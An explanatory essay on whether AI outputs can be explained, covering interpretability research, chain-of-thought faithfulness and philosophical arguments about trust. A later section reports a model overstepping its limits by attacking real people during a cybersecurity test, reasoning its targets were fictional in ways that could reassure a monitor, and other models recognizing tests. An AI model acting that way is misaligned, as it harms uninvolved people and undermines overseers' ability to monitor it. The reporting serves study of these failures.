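Even if researchers found the circuit behind an output and accurately described what each part does, their account would be useless to people if it relied on concepts that no person can learn. Yampolskiy calls some AI decisions incomprehensible in this sense, and he supports the claim with several arguments about the limits of human minds.

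Yampolskiy uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that nobody could fully understand some possible minds. He reasons that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and that some possible minds have far more, so nobody could match every state of such a mind to a different state of their own.

The counting is right, but a person can understand a system without having a separate mental state for each of its states. A 64-bit counter has more than 18 quintillion states, and anyone who knows that it adds one at every tick and goes back to zero after the last number understands it. By the same argument, a large enough hard disk would be incomprehensible. Understanding depends on whether the states follow a pattern that a person can learn, which their number doesn't determine.

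Yampolskiy also points out that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. But people can pack more into each item. The digits 149217761945 are twelve items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who notices the years 1492, 1776 and 1945. People also write things down and divide up the work. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the building blocks of symmetry, in articles totaling more than 10,000 pages.

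Yampolskiy could reply that his definition is about what any one human can completely understand, so a network that a team understands piece by piece would still count as incomprehensible. For most purposes, such as finding the cause of a failure, the team's knowledge would be enough. Beisbart notes that philosophers who study what people can know through AI are moving away from focusing on the unaided individual, as those who study group knowledge already have. But if the role of each part of a network depended on all the other parts, a team of specialists would understand it little better than one specialist could.

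### The gap in intelligence

Parents tell a five-year-old that a seed from daddy and an egg from mommy join together to make a baby, because the child couldn't follow an account of DNA. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger than that between an adult and a child. He predicts that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 are out of human reach, since nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how hard a concept is. On the usual scale, only about one person in 10²³ would score 250, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

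He also accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, but many teenagers learn it. The five-year-old will be able to follow the account of DNA in ten years, but a dog never will. Yampolskiy's argument works only if adults facing a superintelligence are like the dog rather than the child, and the size of the gap in intelligence doesn't show whether they are.

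Yampolskiy draws a sharper comparison from the theory of computation, in which some machines can never do what others can. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, because there is no limit to the number of open brackets it may have to count. He suggests that people would fail to follow a superintelligence in the same way. But a person with enough paper can keep count of the brackets, and Yampolskiy concedes that people would belong to the same class as the superintelligence "given infinite time," so the argument becomes one about time and resources.

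### Wittgenstein's lion and McGinn's closed minds

Yampolskiy opens his paper with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we couldn't understand him, and adapts it to say that if a superintelligence explained itself, we wouldn't understand it. On a common reading, Wittgenstein meant that words get their meaning from the activities around them, and that we share too few of the lion's activities to understand him. His point can't have been about a gap in intelligence, since lions aren't smarter than people. Just before the remark, Wittgenstein describes a traveler who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions and still can't understand its people.

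If so, how well people can understand an AI system depends on what it does and what it learned from, as well as on how capable it is. A language model learns from what people have written about their own activities. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is closer to the lion, because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations. People and the program apparently have something in common because they play the same game.

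The philosopher Colin McGinn's idea of cognitive closure offers a more careful basis for pessimism. A type of mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. The linguist Noam Chomsky's example is a rat that can learn many mazes, but never one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to the link between brain and consciousness, though the link may be natural and another kind of mind might find it simple.

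There are probably things humans can't understand, since it would be surprising if we were the only animals without such limits. But this doesn't tell us which things they are. McGinn argues that the link between mind and brain is one of them, because people know their minds by introspection and their brains through the senses, and neither can reveal what connects the two. With a neural network, by contrast, researchers can read and change every number. If people can't understand what a network has learned, it must be because they lack the concepts needed to make sense of those numbers. Researchers can look for such concepts and try to teach them.

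### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Human concepts seem to fit some chess programs least well in the later layers, where the programs settle on a move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They trained simple detectors to identify, from the activations in one layer, whether a position illustrated a human concept such as control of the center. The detectors were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but typically 50% to 65% by the 15th of 18 layers. Guessing would give about 50%.

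Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift toward "alien representations." Alternatively, the late layers may no longer have needed the information, or may have kept it in a form that simple detectors miss. Even if the late layers use unfamiliar concepts, nobody in this study tried to learn them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a network with a search that plays out possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's activations at each step of a continuation that the search chose and of a worse one that it rejected. They then looked for a list of multipliers for the activations, mostly zeros, that gave the chosen continuation the higher total at every step. For example, if three activations are 5, 2 and 1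 in the chosen continuation and 3, 2 and 4 in the rejected one, the multipliers 1, 0 and 0 give totals of 5 and 3. Such a list, called a concept vector, represents something that the better plan has more of.

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of it, fairly close in strength, preferred different moves. They then filtered the vectors in two ways:

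- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the full version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students learned more from these positions than from random ones. The requirement that the student start out agreeing with the full version less than 20% of the time removed 97.6% of the concepts.
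- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in the activations for AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns for human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked on three or four of the surviving concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage used four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

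| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because there were only four players. They also accept that studying AlphaZero's play may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, like the one used for the student networks, would have helped to rule this out.

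If the result holds up, people can learn at least some concepts that a machine found and human players hadn't used. The result can't show that people can learn all such concepts, because the method searched only for concepts that a single vector can represent and kept only those that a weaker network could learn.

The players also learned more than anyone could explain. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, but came out ahead because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation, but Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what the puzzle had in common with the others for the same concept. They described the concept loosely, as exploiting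 an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims. The player who studied it still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

### New words for what models represent

A concept that people can use but can't define may need a name of its own. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such concepts, as people do when they often refer to something that takes a paragraph to describe. Dutch speakers, for example, have "gezelligheid" for a certain kind of cozy sociability. The authors also think that new words would guard against wishful thinking, because an unfamiliar label would remind researchers to check what it refers to. If researchers find a neuron that responds to happy and unhappy reviews and label it "sentiment," they may assume that it tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment.

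Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary as a single token and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents that token. They trained it on prompts containing the new word, each paired with a better and a worse response. The word came to mean whatever distinguished the better responses.

Two of their three experiments taught Gemma a human concept. In the first, they asked for answers of a specified length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never complied when the request used the word "ensure," but complied much more often when a new word replaced it. In the second, Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. It guessed 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. A new word trained to mean "different from before" made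 its guesses much more varied.

The third experiment went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and graded them itself, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-graded answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the answers it graded lowest. On average, Gemma graded the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

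This difference is modest, and the concept, "enthusiastic, and not a refusal," is easy for anyone to grasp. The researchers also learned what the word meant in the ordinary way, by looking at how the model used it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They expect new words to work best for concepts just outside what people already know, as the chess concepts were for world champions.

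They also consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can combine them to describe anything new. They agree that this may be possible for any concept, but say the descriptions could be too long to be useful, like having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. Their position is therefore more hopeful than their title suggests. If every concept can be described in ordinary language, the difficulty is that the descriptions are long and inconvenient, and a good word can help with both problems.

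Hewitt and colleagues don't expect the gap between human concepts and what models learn to close by itself as models improve. They argue that more capable systems will know more things that people don't, and that people will remain unable to reason about why one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response. This is still a prediction, and nobody has shown that such effects have no explanation people could learn.

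### The conjecture that people can understand networks

Mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can learn most of the concepts that matter in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this assumption openly. They begin with what the field is trying to produce, and define a mechanistic explanation by four conditions:

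- It is about the network itself, and not the larger system around it, such as a chatbot with a search engine.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
- It shows step by step how causes in the network lead to the output.
- Experiments could prove it wrong.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. When Claude said it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59, its account was faithful to the output but not to the steps.

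Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network that has learned to handle new cases already contains an explanation of its behavior, made up of its computations and what its activations represent. Researchers have to extract this explanation and put it into terms people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that affect what a model does but that nobody could translate into human terms. They distinguish these from unfamiliar concepts, which people could learn with effort or a good explanation.

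Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behavior of certain intelligent systems, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both assume people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools, so limits such as being able to hold only seven items in memory at once don't refute them. If the weak version is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers in the field should consider working on something else.

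They offer no arguments for the conjecture, leaving that to later work. It is also hard to test as it stands, because it covers only systems within "some explanatory complexity class," and they have not yet defined these classes. If someone found a network that nobody could understand, a defender could say that it belonged to a different class. The conjecture's terms "important" and "most" also need definitions.

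Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the conjecture to the well-known result that a general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. They suggest that some minds may be universal in a similar way, able to understand anything that comparable minds understand. People can already imitate any computer with enough time and paper, but imitating a computer is different from understanding it. The conjecture requires people to be universal in a further sense that nobody has yet made precise.

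### What would count as an unlearnable concept

The claim that no human can learn a concept covers every person and every way of teaching, including ways nobody has thought of. Failed attempts to teach the concept therefore cannot prove the claim, though one success would refute it. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people call something "impossible" to mean either that somebody has proved from stated assumptions that it can't be done or that "I can't see any way to do that."

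A proof that a model has learned a concept humans cannot grasp would have to show, for example, that any adequate statement of the concept is too long to read in a lifetime. But something that took that long to state might be a huge list of separate facts, like a phone book, rather than a concept.

Experiments could still provide strong evidence that people cannot grasp a concept a model has learned. Researchers would first have to show that the concept is real, by removing it from the network and checking that performance drops. They could then put the best human approximation in its place and measure how much of the performance returns. They would also need to teach the concept to other networks from the same examples they gave people, since people might otherwise have failed because the examples were inadequate. Finally, they would have to try teaching it to many able people over several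 years, with different methods, notations and software.

If people can learn a concept that nobody has learned yet, their scores on new examples should rise with more practice, better teaching or better tools. Their scores should stay where they started under every method if the concept is beyond them, while the networks keep learning. The evidence that a concept is beyond people would be stronger if psychologists could identify which ability people lack, as they might for the rat in the prime-number maze.

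The five chess concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve fall far short of this standard. Suppose the study had doubled the players' chance of solving a puzzle, from 25% to 50%, for every concept. With only four puzzles before and four after, a player would still show no gain on about a third of the concepts by luck alone. That is four or five of the 13, and the actual number was five. No person tried to learn the 97.6% of concepts that the researchers discarded because no suitable student was available.

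The pupils in this study were also among the best chess players alive. An explanation that relies on a concept only they can learn won't help most people. If a bank's network used a concept that took a gifted specialist ten years to master, its decisions could be comprehensible by Yampolskiy's definition, but an applicant who was refused a loan would still not understand why.

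## How much of a model's workings has been explained so far

Nobody has explained a large language model as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained their clock-arithmetic network, but researchers have explained parts of some outputs, including those of commercial models. If the reasons behind AI outputs are merely unknown so far, better methods should keep uncovering more of them. Work published since 2025 gives some idea of whether this is happening.

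### Tracing one output

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work like the nine-number network, process the information at each token. The neurons in MLP layers are an obvious place to look for explanations, but for years many of them seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example comes from an image network, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

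Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this problem by replacing the neurons with units that are easier to read. Their method, developed at Anthropic, works like this:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. The training penalizes errors, and it also penalizes having many units active at once. As a result, many of the units, which they call features, respond to something a person can recognize. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.
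2. They run the model on one prompt and then repeat the run with the substitute in place of the MLP layers. They keep the attention layers looking at the same earlier tokens as in the first run, and add a correction for whatever the features get wrong. The output is then exactly the same as before.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. If a feature has a value of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5. If the other contributions come to −0.5, the later feature gets a total of 1, and it becomes active if that is above its threshold.
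4. They draw these contributions as arrows in a graph that leads from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features while losing about 20% of the behavior explained.
5. They examine what the remaining features respond to, name them, and group those with similar roles.
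6. They change the value of a feature and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In one example, a model given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" completed the acronym with "DAG." The graph has three main paths. "Digital" activates features for putting a D first, "Analytics" activates features for an A in second place, and "Group" activates features for a final G. All of these feed into features for "DAG." Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there.

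Most people can follow this explanation, and it identifies what caused the output. But the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the attention layers draw information from. Their method holds this fixed and doesn't explain it.

The exact match in the second step is also less impressive than it sounds, because the correction guarantees it. Without the correction, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the model to predict. Even a substitute that gives the right output may compute it differently from the model, so the explanation depends on the checks in the last step. The effects measured in those checks generally matched the ones expected from the graphs, with some deviations.

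### Planning a rhyme

The prompt determines the acronym, but a model writing a rhyme has a choice. Suppose a language model is writing a couplet whose first line ends in "light." Since the model produces one token at a time, it could select a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line. Or it could select "night" early and choose the words before it to lead up to it. Both methods might produce the same couplet, so nobody can tell from the poem which one the model used.

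*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) cite a study of this model as support for the idea that a language model may choose its next token to prepare for a later one, such as a likely rhyming word. They describe that evidence as qualitative, and they developed much simpler tests that can be run on many models.

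Researchers have tested models by steering them, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. Across models, they found that steering could change the sound on which a line rhymed, such as "-ight," or the answer to a question, such as "whale."

Activations that researchers can locate and alter help determine the rhyme when a model writes verse. To count as planning, they must also affect the words leading up to it. If researchers steered the model from "night" toward "day," a new line that led naturally to "day" would be much better evidence of a plan than the same line with only the last word changed. Even then, the steering might have made the model work in a way it doesn't when left alone, so researchers also need to find the same activity in runs without steering.

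To rhyme, a model also needs some information about how words sound, even if it was trained only on text. "Light" rhymes with "kite" but not with "eight," although its spelling suggests the opposite. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied a small Llama model with about a billion weights. Their results suggest that it has a rich internal representation of phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words, and uses it for tasks such as rhyming.

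Researchers can partly explain how a model gets from "light" to "night." They have evidence that it represents sounds and prepares for a rhyme before writing it. These findings don't explain why the model wrote "night" rather than "bright," or what in training led it to plan. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the release of Anthropic's circuit-tracing software, described the software's graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

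### Whether neurons were readable all along

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that researchers can study neurons directly, without a substitute network. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find early evidence for the opposite view, called superposition. It holds that a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, and that researchers have to untangle these concepts before they can explain anything.

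Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can have different jobs. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

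Part of the change comes from better tools and newer models. Cammarata also thinks that many neurons only seem to detect a jumble of things because what they detect branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and finally "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

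The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying heavily on a single number.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. For each token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

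That test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron responded only to Ohio, the description "American places" would be wrong but would still separate most of the right passages from random text. A harder test simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, using only its description. The simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that such a repair could achieve. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

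Shone and Dunlap, researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

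Researchers also tried to make a model get facts wrong by altering its neurons. They usually had to change many neurons, but the model's representation of the fact was still interpretable because those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' contributions with the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. The translations can be wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in the text distorts the original lens. Their improved version reduces this noise and filters out spurious words.

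Readable neurons can already help find behaviors that a model's developers have missed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including some set off by a planted trigger. A mortgage lender worried about a fraudster's code word would need this kind of search. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as programs trained on labeled examples.

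### Readable parts in very large numbers

A network of readable neurons could still be too large to understand, like the million-branch decision tree. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%, the limit used in the Goodfire study.

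Larger models needed more neurons to produce one token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Reading descriptions of all 286,000 neurons at one per second would take more than three days without a break.

The same post qualifies Goodfire's figure. The test by Tigges and colleagues left out one group of neurons, which the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included this group, the share that the model kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%.

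These counts show how many neurons are needed to keep the whole prediction nearly intact. Explaining why a model wrote "Queens" and not "New York City" might require far fewer neurons, and a program could look for the influential ones, as in circuit tracing. Still, the results suggest that larger models take more work to explain completely, even if each neuron is easy to read. The counts also don't test Cammarata's claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

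### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same kind of mistake in research on neural networks.

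The paper uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The researchers fed the network 300 sentences from film reviews and found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple detector they trained on the activations also identified positive reviews better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing.

The detector can succeed because even a random network turns different words into different numbers. From labeled examples, the detector can learn which numbers go with "wonderful" and which with "awful." In that case the detector has learned about opinions, and a researcher would be wrong to credit the network with this knowledge.

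Other popular methods have the same weakness. Maps meant to show which parts of an image affected a network's output can look just as plausible after someone scrambles the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders, close relatives of the substitute network in circuit tracing, find features that look meaningful even in transformers with random weights. A sensible name for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the corresponding concept.

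One remedy is to repeat every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and count only what the trained network adds. For detectors like the one above, this removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Its proponents consider this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

Interventions, the last step of circuit tracing, provide a separate check. Suppressing the "DAG" features should make the model less likely to write "DAG" if they help cause that output, but should leave the output unchanged if they merely happen to be active at the same time. Interventions are therefore stronger evidence than the labels on the graph.

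Researchers should also learn something from a method that they couldn't have found more easily without it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested detectors built from sparse autoencoder features against stronger conventional methods. In many settings where the features had seemed to help, they had no advantage over these methods.

### Two research teams change their goals

Neel Nanda, who led the work on clock arithmetic, is now on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025, he and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would instead choose specific problems in advanced AI safety that suited its skills, try to solve them, and measure its progress by experiment.

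Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main focus had long been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how these interact. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to find out why models misbehave and to detect unwanted behavior that does not show in what a model writes.

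Neither change shows that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, because models have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why. But two of the field's leading teams evidently don't expect to finish reverse-engineering large models soon enough to rely on it. At present, the explanation of a whole model is more accurately described as too much work to find than as unknown so far. A narrower question, such as how a model completed an acronym, may be answerable with a known method and some patience.

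### Asking the model

Asking the model for its reasons would take far less work. Many models also write a chain of thought, the step-by-step text before an answer, which looks like a record of how they reached that answer.

A faithful chain of thought would mention whatever made a difference to the answer. To test this, an experimenter can ask a multiple-choice chemistry question twice, the second time adding that a professor favors answer C. Suppose the model switches from A to C, and its chain of thought gives a chemical argument for C without mentioning the professor. The remark changed the answer, so the chain of thought omits a cause, even if the argument is sound. The test can't show that a chain of thought is complete, because there may be other influences that the experimenter didn't vary.

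*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies from 2023 in which explanations written by language models, including chains of thought, often failed to match the computation behind their answers. Models trained on human writing are good at producing plausible explanations, and many different ones can fit the same answer.

Recent models may be getting harder to follow through their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. Researchers could therefore get better at reading neurons and circuits while people learn less from the text.

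Models might still have some access to their own internals. According to a summary on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. Such evidence has to rule out guessing. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding, for example, could have come from textbook descriptions of arithmetic. A report counts as introspection only if the internal state itself causes it and the model cannot work out the right answer from the conversation.

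Even a model that passed such a test for some states might be unable to explain its outputs. People can notice that they are hungry without knowing which hormones caused it. Similarly, a model might detect that a certain concept is active in its middle layers but have no access to the process that turned this concept into an answer.

### Replaying a model's decision

Researchers can also investigate a decision by putting the model back in the same situation and changing one thing at a time to see what makes a difference. This doesn't require reading the model's internals or relying on its account of itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs,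 according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated characters in the exercise, so it may have attacked because it mistook real people for fictional ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

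On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack and added evidence that the main target, a software maintainer, was a real person outside the test. In one set of runs, they let the model continue its task while a simulator supplied made-up responses so that nothing reached the internet. In another, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

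If the mistake about the target explained the attack, the attacks should have stopped once the model's answers became correct. They didn't:

| Change to the summary | What Mythos 5 said when asked | What it did when it continued |
|---|---|---|
| About four pieces of evidence, on average | From this point, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and not allowed | Kept attacking |
| 16 pieces of evidence | Usually the same | Attacked in every sample |
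| 16 pieces of evidence and a section forbidding the attack | Not reported | Attacked in 3 of 25 samples |

The evidence about the target changed what the model said but not how often it attacked. The prohibition stopped most of the attacks, though three attacks in 25 despite a direct prohibition is still a high rate. These findings are useful for preventing further attacks, and researchers could learn them without identifying any neurons.

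A modified version of the simple explanation could still be true. What a model says when questioned may differ from what it represents while working, and Mythos 5 may have continued to treat the target as fictional during the task. It often reasoned as if the target were fictional, on poor grounds. For example, it concluded that the target must be an AI because the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

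Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted how often they appeared. All of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Random mistakes would presumably have supported both sides, so the researchers suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning," starting from the conclusion that let the task continue and then producing arguments for it. On this account, the model's pursuit of the task produced both the attack and the belief that the target was simulated, so the belief did not cause the attack in the ordinary way.

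The chain of thought was an unreliable guide here too. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The reasoning in the other runs gave no sign that the model had weighed the harm. When a model did discuss harm, it often then argued that the target or setting was simulated, which could reassure a monitor.

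Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Replays also work only if the model takes them for the real situation. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra's results because it so often recognized that it was in a simulation. Another model, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but this may be partly because it suspected a test. If a model suspects a test, a replay can explain how it acts in tests but reveal little about how it acts elsewhere.

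The experiments do not explain why Mythos 5's actions differed from its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because it would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

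## What the claim is used to argue about trust, safety and responsibility

People who ask why an AI system gave an output usually want to know whether to rely on it, whether anyone can keep the system from doing harm, or who should answer for the result. Some writers argue that because nobody can explain a system, people shouldn't trust it, can't control it, or can't hold anyone responsible for what it does, but each conclusion needs a further premise.

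### Trust based on a record

The argument for distrust depends on the premise that people should trust an output only if somebody can explain it. The same standard would rule out many things that people reasonably trust. For about seventy years, doctors relied on aspirin because it worked, even though nobody knew how it relieved pain.

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this kind of trust for computer simulations. Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can go through all the steps of a large simulation, but they argue that a belief is still justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives true results most of the time. They take the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but when a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next will probably be good too.

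Durán and Formanek call their view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources. Engineers can check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can build different models and see whether these agree. They can look at how well the same techniques worked in the past, and ask experts whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

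For example, researchers compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one that followed each simulated person and one that followed whole populations connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5–10% more of the population would be affected. The researchers traced this difference to its simplifying assumption that people within a population mix evenly.

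In Goldman's version, beliefs based on a reliable process can be justified even if the person doesn't know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect a researcher who relies on a check to have reasons for thinking that the check works, though they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the view to medicine. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, they argue, hospital staff are justified in believing that its doses are right, even though nobody can say how it arrived at them. They doubt that a second program to explain the first would add much, because the second may be just as opaque.

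This objection to explanation programs is too strong. Researchers can test an explanation without understanding the program that produced it, by changing an input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as one more source of evidence that a system is reliable.

They also distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. A full explanation of the algorithm wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about how to weigh the risks.

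### Where the record runs out

The main objection to computational reliabilism is that a system's track record covers only the kinds of cases that produced it. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one. But when a system is opaque, it can be hard to tell which situations are similar.

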